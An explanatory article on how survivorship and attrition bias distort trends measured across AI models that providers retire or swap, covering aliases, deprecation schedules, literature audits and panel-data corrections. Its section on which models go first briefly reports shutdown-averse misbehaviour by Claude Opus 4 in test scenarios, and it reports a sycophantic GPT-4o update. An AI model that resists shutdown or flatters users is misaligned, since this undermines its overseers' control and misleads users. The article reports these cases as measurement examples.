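# Survivorship and attrition bias in measuring how AI models change over time

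## How an average can move when no model changes

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the units that remain as representative of all that ever existed. A list of the mutual funds open today leaves out the funds that closed, many of them after poor returns, so an average over the list makes fund managers look better than they were. Attrition bias is a related error that arises when researchers follow a group over time and the members who drop out differ from those who stay.

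Survivorship and attrition bias can both affect claims that AI is getting safer, more accurate or more capable. Companies withdraw most AI models within a year or two of release and replace them with others, so a test of the models on the market in 2024 may have hardly any models in common with a test of those on the market in 2026. If the average scores differ, some models may have changed, or the later test may only have covered different models.

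### Names, versions and retirement

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which don't change after training unless the developer trains the model further. Developers of the leading commercial models keep these files private. Outsiders use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), sending it text along with the model's name and receiving an answer. A researcher who repeats a test a year later can send the same text and name, but has to rely on the company to run the same model under that name.

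A model name can be a snapshot, which refers to a version that the provider says is fixed and usually includes a date, or an alias, which the provider may point at a different version later. On its *GPT-5.5* page, OpenAI lists the alias gpt-5.5 and the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and recommends snapshots to customers who want consistent behaviour.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can be moved to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot that the company will not update. Google moves its "latest" names to each new release, and says even its "stable" models "usually don't change". It switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in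 May. Anyone who tested that name every month from the start of the year to June therefore tested at least three models.

Outsiders can have trouble finding out later when such a switch happened. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Someone replied with a list of aliases and the snapshot each one pointed to. Such a list shows where an alias pointed on the day someone compiled it, but not when it started pointing there.

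Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will withdraw a model, and retirement, which OpenAI calls "shutdown", is the date after which it no longer serves the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days between the two for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and lists among the downsides that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has also committed to preserving the weights, so a retired model is inaccessible but could in principle return. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, models are usually deprecated around a year after release.

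A request to a retired model normally fails, which alerts the researcher that the model is gone. But on 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script that tested gemini-3.7-flash every week would have continued to run, recording Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers under the old label.

A model also doesn't always become unavailable to everyone at once. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon sets its own dates for its cloud service, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 13 November 2026 as the end of life for the same model in three Asian regions. Since September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a new research group cannot test them.

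### Panels and the loss of members

Statisticians studied this problem in panels long before there were AI models to test. A panel is a set of units, such as households or AI models, that researchers measure at several dates, called waves. A panel is unbalanced if some units are missing from some waves because they left or arrived late. Attrition is the loss of units between waves.

NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a University of Michigan research network on long-running surveys, explains that if members drop out at random, a study has fewer cases and less power to detect an effect, but its estimates remain valid. Their validity is in doubt when the losses are not random.

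Even heavy, selective losses can be fairly harmless. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (*An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, 1998) examined the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began following American families in 1968 and had lost about half of its original members by 1989. They found that people with unstable earnings, marriages and migration histories were more likely to leave, but they found no strong evidence that the losses had seriously distorted the survey's picture of the population. Those traits explained very little of the attrition, and some of the differences between leavers and stayers were temporary.

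Attrition is a bigger concern with AI models than with national surveys. A survey has thousands of members, who leave for their own reasons. A panel of AI models may have only a dozen, so losing one can change the average a lot. A handful of companies also decide which models to withdraw, and they generally start with the older ones.

A composition effect is the part of a change in an average that comes from a change in which units are included. The American labour market had a large one in April 2020, when the economy lost 21 million jobs and average hourly earnings were about 8 percent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since the series began in 2006. *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth* (Rouse and Gimbel, 2021), published by the White House, explains the increase with three imaginary workers who earn $10, $20 and $60 an hour, an average of $30. When the lowest-paid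 worker loses her job, the average rises to $40, and when she gets it back, the average falls by 25 percent, even though nobody's hourly wage has changed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributed the April rise in average wages, 7.5 percent after inflation, largely to job losses among lower-paid workers. But the Atlanta Fed's *A Couple of Insights from the April Current Population Survey* (2020) reported that wage growth had slowed from 3.7 percent in February to 3.3 percent in April. The Atlanta Fed's tracker compares the wages of people who had a job both in that month and a year earlier, so workers who had just lost their jobs could not raise the result by dropping out of the data.

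Changes in composition still had some effect. The Atlanta Fed attributed most of the slowdown to a fall in the share of workers aged 16 to 24, whose median wage growth had been about 7.8 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for all workers. Following the same people removes the false jump in the level of pay, but the people who can be followed may not have typical raises.

### A worked example with four models

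Suppose testers send a fixed set of dangerous requests to every model on the market and record how often each model gives a harmful answer. In year one there are three models. Model A gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 60 percent, so the mean is 30 percent. Before the next round of tests, C's developer retires it, and a new model, D, enters the market and gives harmful answers 15 percent of the time. A and B behave exactly as before, but the mean falls to 15 percent.

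The average rate of harmful answers has halved, although no model has changed. The whole drop comes from removing C. Without it, the average of A and B is 15, and adding D, whose rate is also 15, does not change that.

The average can also rise while developers improve their models. By year three, the developers of A and B have replaced them with successors. A's successor gives harmful answers 8 percent of the time instead of 10, and B's 16 percent instead of 20, so both developers have cut the rate by a fifth. But D leaves the market and a new model, E, enters at 60 percent, so the mean rises from 15 to 28 percent.

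| Harmful answers (%) | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its successor | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| B, then its successor | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| C | 60 | retired | retired |
| D | not yet released | 15 | retired |
| E | not yet released | not yet released | 60 |
| Mean of the models on offer | 30 | 15 | 28 |

Models that continued or had a successor showed no change in the first interval and a modest improvement in the second. But a reporter who saw only the bottom row would write that AI became much safer and then nearly as dangerous as before.

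Survivorship bias would distort the same history in another way. A researcher who starts in year two might look up the year-one scores of the models still on sale. Only A and B have any, and they averaged 15. The resulting chart is flat, which is correct for A and B, but its year-one average is half the average for all models available then, because it leaves out C. The same events can therefore show a steep fall or no change, depending on whether the analyst averages every model present at each date or only those that lasted.

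### Four questions behind one line

People often take a single trend line to answer four different questions, and in the example the answers disagree.

One question is how a given model changes over time. Models A and B did not change from year one to year two, and C has no second measurement. Only repeated tests of the same snapshot can answer this question, and the fall in the average from 30 to 15 is an error if read as an answer to it.

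A customer who stays with one developer and upgrades when told to will care more about that developer's successive models. The relevant evidence here is the drop from 10 for A to 8 for its successor, and the corresponding change from B to its successor. C has no successor and E has no predecessor, so neither belongs in the comparison, even if they move the mean a lot.

Another measure is the lowest rate on the market, which was 10 in both of the first two years and then 8. C and E do not affect it. Even if a developer released a model that gave harmful answers to every request, the lowest rate would not change, so it is a reasonable guide to what is technically achievable but a poor guide to what the public encounters. It can also rise without any model getting worse, if the provider of the best model retires it and nobody offers one as good.

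Finally, if the question is about the average model on offer or in use, the change caused by composition may be the correct answer. Because C was retired, someone who picked a model at random in year two ran half the risk of a harmful answer that they would have run in year one. That reduction in risk is real even though A and B did not change. A regulator who wants to know what the public encounters has no reason to remove the effect.

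The average for models on offer can still differ from the average for models in use, because the means in the table count each model once, whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million. Suppose that in year three E handles 2 percent of all requests and the successors of A and B share the rest equally. The rate of harmful answers per request is then about 13 percent, which is below year two's 15 percent if the three models of that year had equal traffic. If E instead handles half of all requests, the rate is 36 percent. The list of models and their scores are the same in both cases, so whether users are safer than the year before depends on market shares, which model tests do not measure.

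### What can change under a trend line

So far only the list of models has varied. In practice four things can change between two points on a chart: the models, the way providers serve them, the test items, and the judges who score the answers.

The set of models being measured changes when some leave and others enter, and also when a provider puts new weights behind an old name. If the name is an alias, the provider tells users in advance that this can happen. ChatGPT often shows the name of a product line. For example, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, and kept the same name.

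A serving change alters how a provider runs a model without changing its weights. Examples include a new system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), a new filter or a new default setting. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID, but the promise does not cover the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them or the sampling logic that picks each next word. The company warns that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. If a stricter classifier blocks more requests, the measured rate of harmful answers falls and users are better protected, even though the model itself is unchanged.

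Providers can also remove a setting that an earlier wave relied on. Researchers often fix the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of words is, so that repeated runs are comparable. Anthropic removed that parameter in the October 2026 version of its API, which returns an error for any request that includes it. A team that ran its first wave at a temperature of zero cannot repeat the procedure with that version.

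Changing the mix of questions on a test produces a composition effect, just as changing the mix of models does. Suppose model A never gives a harmful answer to crude requests but does so for 20 percent of cleverly disguised ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, its rate of harmful answers is 10 percent. If the next edition has three disguised requests for every crude one, the rate rises to 15 percent even though A has not changed.

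The judge, which decides whether an answer counts as harmful, is either a human rater or, very often, another language model. Suppose one judge marks 100 of A's 1,000 answers as harmful and a stricter judge marks 150 of the same answers. Switching to the stricter judge raises A's measured rate from 10% to 15%. Researchers who have kept the old answers can detect this by having the new judge score them, since the stored answers have not changed.

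A hosted model used as a judge can be retired, just like the models it scores. OpenAI will shut down its two remaining dated GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. Any study that uses one of them through the standard API to score answers will then need another judge, even if every model under test is still available. The company also scheduled its Evals service, including the graders that customers had used to score model outputs, to close on 30 November 2026.

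## How quickly models disappear from the record

On 3 December 2025, Anthropic served ten models through its own API. According to Anthropic's published dates, it had retired eight of them a year later, so a researcher who had tested all ten could have retested only two. Anthropic is due to retire one of those two on 22 January 2027.

That list covers a single company. Two broader audits of the scientific literature, from September and November 2026, counted the papers that relied on models that had since been withdrawn or were about to be withdrawn.

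### Papers that outlive their models

For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for articles from 2022 to March 2026. They used GPT-4o to search 61,077 abstracts for existing language models that each paper's researchers had applied to a biomedical task. They then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. A paper that used three models counts as three mentions.

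In 42 percent of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median gap from publication to retirement was 538 days. The model had already been retired at publication in only 2.9 percent of mentions, so in most cases a reader could have rerun the work at first. That share was much higher for some models. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

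The 42 percent figure depends heavily on one date, 23 October 2026, when OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 to shut down. These four models make up almost two-thirds of the mentions behind the figure, according to the audit's figures for each model. If OpenAI had chosen a date a year later, the share would have been much lower. The share could also be higher now, because the audit treated GPT-4o, which about 1,300 papers used, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI plans to shut down its last dated snapshots in January 2027.

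The median of 538 days leaves out models without a retirement date, including every model whose weights anyone can download, so it underestimates how long the model behind a typical paper lasts.

The audit also covered only abstracts, so it missed models named only in a paper's main text. It excluded papers whose abstracts identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Two reviewers checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96.2 percent accurate. Most of the errors were models that GPT-4o had missed.

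In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used the full text of 74,029 papers published since 2018 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They had Gemma 4, an open-weight model, list every model run in each paper. Its accuracy was 94.6 percent in a manual check of 100 papers, and a second model's extractions agreed with Gemma's 96.7 percent of the time. They found 20,575 papers that used at least one closed model (one whose weights are private) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and checked the status of those models on 24 June 2026.

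| Closed-model papers in the ACL Anthology | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used at least one model since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one model since shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every closed model used has been shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The share falls steeply because many papers test several models. A paper that compared ten models counts toward the 34.3 percent as soon as one of them is shut down, even though anyone can still repeat the test on the other nine.

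Only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. When a paper named only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the official dates for that family, reasoning that providers usually discontinue a whole line at once. But OpenAI is retiring the dated snapshots of GPT-4o at different times, so researchers who named only GPT-4o may have used a version that is gone or one that still works. Dong and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because more than a quarter of the mentions matched no dated release. That is reasonable for the unmatched mentions, but matching by family name can make the totals too high or too low.

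They also report that the number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. When OpenAI deprecates a model as popular as GPT-4, which appears in 6,513 of the papers, this count rises by thousands in a single day. The increase therefore doesn't mean that models were disappearing three times as fast.

Because both audits count papers, they give popular models far more weight than obscure ones. They are a good guide to how much published work nobody can rerun, but a weaker guide to what share of its models a panel will lose. Estimating that share requires a count of models, like the one from Anthropic's list.

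### Deprecated models and unreachable ones

The actual loss is smaller than 71.6 percent, because a deprecated model keeps working until its provider retires it. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 and had not set a retirement date as of December.

The meaning of "deprecated" also varies. In early 2026, Anthropic defined a deprecated model as one that was closed to new customers but open to existing ones. By December, it defined one as a model that still works but that the company no longer recommends. GitHub (2026) uses the word for outright removal. On 1 September it "deprecated" Claude Opus 4.6 in most of Copilot, its coding assistant, so a study that reached the model through Copilot lost access that day. Anthropic continued to serve the model through its own API and promised not to retire it before February 2027.

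For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested models through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he sent them requests again on 17 August, the host no longer served ten of the fifteen models he had named, including four of the eight in his main ranking. The host's error message gave a retirement date for each, which rules out a temporary fault.

Fifteen models on one host are too few to give a general rate of loss, and five of the fifteen were substitutes that Sarkar had only probed. The host also specialised in open models. It dropped Google's Gemma 3 12B, but the weights are downloadable, so a researcher with suitable hardware can still run the model. That would change how the model is served, though, and Sarkar scored the models as this host ran them.

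His results also show how such losses can change an average. The ranking measured how consistently a model answered when it received the same request several times, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The eight models averaged 0.74. The four that remained in August averaged 0.66, because the two most consistent models were gone. Comparing the two averages would have shown an apparent fall in consistency of about a tenth, even if no model had changed. This is not evidence that hosts tend to drop consistent models, because only four models left and the top score rested on just three prompts.

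### Which models go first

Providers choose which models to retire, so models do not leave a panel at random. One reason they retire models is expense. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models the company serves.

The ten models that Anthropic served in December 2025 show the pattern. The table counts months from the date in each model's name.

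| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
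| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | none announced | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 15 |

Age explains most of the order, but not all. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Claude 3 Haiku lasted longer than any other model in the table and was retired two months after its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of the ten with no retirement announced, although it is slightly older than Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the idea that models that cost little to serve stay available longer, though ten models from one company can't establish it.

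Falling use gives a provider another reason to retire a model. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced the scientific use of 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them. Use of a typical model rose after release, peaked and then declined. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half of its peak. Lifespan was 23 percent shorter for each later year of release. The year of release predicted lifespan better than a model's size, its design or whether its weights were public.

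These figures measure when scientists lose interest in a model, which can happen long before or after its provider retires it. They may also somewhat exaggerate how much lifespans have shortened. The data end in 2025, and a model still gaining users then has no peak to measure, so the analysis includes only the recent models that peaked early. The effect is probably modest, since Trišović could estimate a lifespan for 57 of the 62 models.

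Some models become unavailable for reasons unrelated to age, cost or use. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5 as active in December, so a model can also leave a panel and come back.

Selective exit could, for example, distort the measured trend in how models react to being replaced. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4's aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave in fictional test scenarios that left it no other option. Fiora Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to deprecation than older ones. Starlight writes on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that objects to model retirements.

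The essay is unfinished and relies on the group's own data. But if the finding is right, each retirement of an older Claude model lowers the average aversion among the models still available. Someone who surveyed the available models before and after Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026 could have recorded a drop in average aversion even if no new model had come out. The difference between older and newer models would be real, but the survey's trend would partly reflect Anthropic's retirement schedule.

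### What outlasts retirement

Nobody can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that researchers have already downloaded. In the ACL Anthology, 22,883 papers used at least one open-weight language model, more than used a closed one. Biomedical researchers use open-weight models much less, and only 12 percent of the mentions in Wolfrath and colleagues' audit were of such models.

Open weights protect individual studies, but they can skew a long-running panel. As companies retire closed models and open ones remain available, the models researchers can still test become less representative of the models people used. The models that remain are also mostly small. In the ACL papers, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) accounted for 44 percent of mentions of open-weight models whose size Dong and colleagues could determine.

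For closed models, the weights survive only if the developer keeps them. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise public access to the models. It also promised to write a report on each model it deprecates, including an interview with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In December 2026 the commitment still stood, and Anthropic said it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

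Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude 3 Opus, available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying users of its chat service, and to others through the API on request. Wolfrath and colleagues' audit lists the model as retired and links it to 70 papers, but a researcher who requests API access may well be able to rerun those studies.

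Anthropic chose to keep Claude 3 Opus available because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. The company describes it as its most aligned model at the time of its release, and has not committed to keeping other models available. Using Claude 3 Opus to represent the behaviour of AI models from early 2024 would be the same mistake as judging all investment funds by the ones still open.

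Stored outputs can also outlast a model. Sarkar had saved 293 raw answers in which models listed the rules and other parts of a prompt. After half of the models in his ranking had disappeared, he could still compare these answers with the labels in the original prompts without sending any new requests. On average, the models had found 86 percent of the labelled parts, but about one in five of the parts they claimed to have copied from the prompt matched no label. He could calculate this even for Gemma 3 12B, which was no longer running. A new grader can also score stored answers, which puts retired and current models on one scale.

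Stored answers can't show how a model that is no longer available would respond to new prompts. Sarkar later gave a different set of prompts to eleven available models, only four of which were among the original eight. Those four ranked in broadly the same order as before, but they were too few to show whether the ranking carried over to the new prompts.

Dong and colleagues want authors to say in each paper what will remain available after a hosted model is retired. Authors could release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Dong and colleagues found no such item in the four existing checklists they examined, including those of the ACL and NeurIPS conferences.

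A leaderboard can at least preserve a retired model's score, though practice varies. Chatbot Arena, which rates models by public votes, removes models from its voting pool. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, has a written rule that "evaluated models are never removed". Each score stays on the leaderboard permanently, tied to the version of the judging panel that produced it, and is labelled if the model's API is no longer available. By default, the leaderboard shows only models released in the last 12 months, but visitors can change a filter to see the rest. Burkert and colleagues also store the models' translations, so a later panel could re-score a retired model, although the rule doesn't require this.

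Such a rule can't restore models withdrawn before the first test. Burkert and colleagues ran their tests between March and July 2026, and all ten of their Anthropic models date from May 2025 or later. By March, Anthropic had withdrawn every older model from general API access except Claude 3 Haiku.

This affects their finding that the average translation score for the least-resourced languages rises from 0.33 to 0.51 when plotted against model release date. They warn that each point is a different model and that few of the models predate 2025. The early part of the trend therefore depends on the few 2024 models still being served in 2026, and models no longer available by then may have translated better or worse.

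## What attrition does to an estimated trend

A panel that loses models can still give a correct trend, depending on why the models left and especially on whether their exit was related to the behaviour researchers want to track. Econometricians worked this out for surveys of people and firms, and most of their reasoning is based on one short equation.

### The panel equation

Let y(i,t) be the score of model i at wave t. In the examples below, the score is again the percentage of harmful answers. The usual way to describe a panel splits each score into three parts:

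y(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + e(i,t)

Here a(i) is the level of model i, which is the same in every wave. The term d(t) is a shift that affects all models equally at wave t, and is the trend researchers want to estimate. The term e(i,t) covers everything specific to model i at wave t, such as chance variation in its answers or an update that no other model received. The indicator s(i,t) equals 1 if researchers could test model i at wave t and 0 if they could not.

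A raw mean covers only the models with s(i,t) = 1, so it equals d(t) plus the averages of a(i) and e(i,t) over those models. If exit is unrelated to a and e, those averages change only by chance and the mean follows d(t). If models with a high a(i) tend to leave, the average a(i) falls from wave to wave, which lowers the mean regardless of how d(t) changes.

Suppose four new models, again called A, B, C and D, start at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Every model that stays gets 2 points worse at each wave, and the worst one leaves after each wave.

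| Harmful answers (%) | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| C | 30 | 32 | gone |
| D | 40 | gone | gone |
| Raw mean | 25 | 22 | 19 |

Lower scores are better in this example. The true shift is +2 points a wave, so every surviving model gets worse, but each exit lowers the average a(i) by 5. The raw mean therefore falls by 3 points a wave, which looks like an improvement.

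A fixed-effects regression avoids this error by comparing each model only with itself. It subtracts the model's average score, over the waves in which researchers tested it, from each of its scores. Since a(i) is the same in those waves, the subtraction removes it, and the regression correctly estimates a rise of 2 points in each interval. D has only one score, so the subtraction leaves zero and D adds nothing to the estimate. C contributes only to the estimate for the first interval.

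*Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models* (Verbeek and Nijman, 1992) shows that fixed effects give an unbiased estimate if the expected value of e(i,t) − ē(i) is zero for every pattern of presence and absence, where ē(i) is the average of e(i,t) over the waves in which model i was available. The condition does not involve a(i), so exit can depend on a model's lasting level to any degree. Exit can also depend on e(i,t), provided that this shifts all of a model's errors by the same amount, because the fixed effect absorbs a constant shift.

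Another common method, random effects, treats each a(i) as a random draw and also uses the differences between models. That makes it more precise than fixed effects if exit is unrelated to a(i) and e(i,t), but it can be biased where fixed effects is not, including in the panel in the table.

### When the measured behaviour causes the exit

Fixed effects fail when exit depends on e(i,t). Suppose four models each give harmful answers 20 percent of the time. Before the second wave, their developers update all four, raising the rate to 30 percent in two and lowering it to 10 percent in the other two. The developers notice the two bad updates and withdraw those models before the researchers return. The withdrawn models have no second score, so a fixed-effects regression estimates the change from only the two that improved. It shows a drop of 10 percentage points, although the average change across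 all four models was zero.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April because of this behaviour. A researcher who measured sycophancy in ChatGPT on the first of every month would have tested only before the update and after its withdrawal, and might have found no change. Anyone who tested a dated snapshot through the API would have missed the episode however often they tested.

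If the update had been less sycophantic, it would probably have stayed long enough to appear in the May wave. So when developers remove bad updates quickly, the updates that outsiders test look better than the ones users received. More frequent testing reduces this bias. A daily test would have caught the April update, which no adjustment to the monthly scores could have revealed.

Attrition can also bias the estimated trend upward if a model's bad score is recorded before it leaves. Suppose four models each have an underlying rate of harmful answers of 20 percent, and all score 20 at the first wave. At the second, by chance, two score 30 and two score 10. Their developers retire the two that scored 30. At the third wave, the remaining two score 20 again, so their rate seems to have doubled since the second. A fixed-effects regression on all three waves estimates no change in the first interval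 and a rise of 5 points in the second, although no model's underlying rate has changed.

In *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, Linnainmaa (2010) studied the same effect in mutual funds. A fund that closes after a run of bad luck leaves a record that understates its manager's skill, and funds don't close because of good luck. He compares this to families that keep having children until they have a boy. Half of all the children are still girls, but the share of girls in the average family is only about 31 percent. An average across funds is biased in the same way because it gives short, unlucky records as much weight as long ones.

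Linnainmaa estimated from 2,599 American funds that the records made the average manager look worse by 0.76 to 0.85 percentage points a year, depending on how he adjusted returns for risk. The estimate relies on a model of how investors learn about funds, because nobody can observe what a closed fund would have earned. The equivalent in AI would be a model that its developer retired after an unluckily bad evaluation, since its last score would tend to overstate how badly it behaved.

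### What the missing scores could have been

Researchers can put limits on the second-wave mean for the panel in the table without assuming anything about why D left. The rates of A, B and C at that wave add up to 66, and D's missing rate must lie between 0 and 100. The mean for all four models is therefore at least 66/4, or 16.5 percent, and at most 166/4, or 41.5 percent.

The mean at the first wave was 25 percent, so the scores are compatible with any change from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 16.5. They do not establish whether the mean rose or fell. By the third wave, when C is also missing, the mean could be anywhere from 9.5 to 59.5 percent.

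The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which assumes only that the missing values lie within known limits. The width of the range equals the share of missing units times the length of the scale. On a 100-point scale, the range is 25 points wide if one model out of four is missing, and a tenth of a point wide if a survey loses one person in a thousand.

The four-model mean rises if D's second score is above 34. D scored 40 at the first wave, so anyone who claims that the average fell must believe that D got worse by more than 6 points while the other three improved by 2. Evidence about that could come from the developer's release notes or other tests of D. If the question is only what customers could use at the second wave, D doesn't matter and the answer is 22.

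The economist David Lee devised narrower bounds for randomised experiments. Suppose researchers offer job training to 100 people chosen at random from 200, then compare the two groups' wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and there are 80 of them in the trained group and 60 in the other. The extra 20 workers make the groups hard to compare. Lee's method drops the 20 best-paid workers from the trained group to get the lowest plausible effect of training on wages, or drops the 20 worst-paid to get the highest.

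The bounds assume that training never keeps anyone out of a job they would otherwise have had. They also apply only to people who would have worked with or without the training. Since nobody decides at random which AI models to retire, a trend across models usually fails the random assignment requirement, and Manski's wider bounds are safer.

### Corrections and what they assume

Researchers who want a single estimate rather than a range have to assume something about why units leave. In *Attrition bias in experimental and panel data*, Hausman and Wise (1979) analyzed an experiment in Gary, Indiana, that guaranteed families a minimum income. People with high wages had little to gain from the payments, so they had less reason to stay. To account for this, Hausman and Wise estimated an equation for earnings together with an equation for staying in the study, and allowed the unexplained parts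 of the two to be correlated.

James Heckman's selection model follows the same idea, often in two steps. The researcher first estimates each unit's probability of staying, using information available for both leavers and stayers. The researcher then uses that probability to calculate the average error to expect among units that stayed, and adds it to the main regression as an extra variable, which removes the bias if the method works.

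The calculation usually assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects exit but has no direct connection with the outcome. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for one in the Michigan income panel and found none they could defend. Interviewer quality might have worked, since a good interviewer may persuade people to stay, but the survey's staff assigned interviewers according to respondents' characteristics. Payments for taking part were also unsuitable because they had changed only with inflation.

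For AI models, the cost of serving a model is a doubtful candidate. It affects when a provider retires the model, but it also depends heavily on the model's size, which can affect how the model behaves.

Mutual funds allow a rare check on Heckman's method, because researchers can find the returns of funds that later closed. Using the full data, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that each additional percentage point of expenses went with a return 1.15 points lower. When they kept only funds that survived for five years, the figure dropped to 0.44. Heckman's correction raised it to 0.71, removing a little over a third of the error.

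In a simpler regression with expenses as the only explanatory variable, the correction made the error larger. The estimate was 1.14 from the full data, 0.85 from the survivors and 0.72 after the correction. Carhart and colleagues attribute such failures to omitting past performance, which predicts both survival and later returns. A researcher with data on only the survivors would not have known which of the two corrections had helped.

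Verbeek and Nijman proposed tests that need no theory of why units leave. One compares the fixed-effects estimate from units present at every wave with the estimate from all available records. If exit is harmless, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Another adds the number of waves each unit took part in to a random-effects regression. If exit is harmless, that number should not predict the outcome after controlling for the other variables.

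Passing these tests may be only weak evidence that an estimate is unbiased. In one simulated panel with three waves, fixed effects applied to the complete records understated a true relationship by 90 percent. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test of fixed effects would detect a problem in fewer than 17 percent of samples of 500 units. In another case, a test of random effects had a 77 percent chance of detecting a problem, but that test doesn't establish whether fixed effects are reliable.

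With only two waves, the test of fixed effects can't work. A unit tested once adds nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, so the estimate from all records is identical to the estimate from complete records alone. In the example with the two withdrawn updates, both would show a false improvement of 10 points.

Inverse probability weighting gives extra weight to the remaining units that most resemble those that left. Suppose eight models are available at the first wave, four with a rate of 10 percent and four with a rate of 40 percent, so the mean is 25 percent. Two of the four worse models then leave, and the mean first-wave rate of the remaining six is 20 percent. Because models at 40 percent had a one-in-two chance of staying, each of the two that stayed counts twice, which restores the mean to 25 percent. The researcher uses the same weights for the second-wave rates.

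Fitzgerald and colleagues show that weighting works even if exit depends on earlier values of the outcome, as it does here. It requires that, among units with the same recorded history, those that leave would have had the same average current score as those that stay. A sudden change that causes an immediate exit breaks this assumption, so weighting would not have helped with the GPT-4o update. Weighting also requires every type of unit to have some chance of staying. The panel of A, B, C and D fails this requirement because the worst model always leaves, and no similar model remains to be given more weight in its place.

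### Heavy losses with little bias, and lighter losses with more

The Michigan income panel shows how a survey can remain useful after losing half its members, even when those who leave differ from those who stay. Among men aged 25 to 64 who headed a household in 1968, those who stayed throughout earned an average of $21,345 that year, in 1982 dollars, compared with $17,011 for those who left at some point. About 53 percent of the leavers had not finished high school, compared with 32 percent of the stayers.

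To check whether these differences had made the panel unrepresentative, Fitzgerald and colleagues compared it with the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that regularly draws new samples and so doesn't accumulate losses over decades. By 1989, male household heads in the Michigan panel earned $23,481 on average, only about 2 percent more than the $22,970 in the government survey, and 81 percent of them were married, compared with 79 percent in the government survey.

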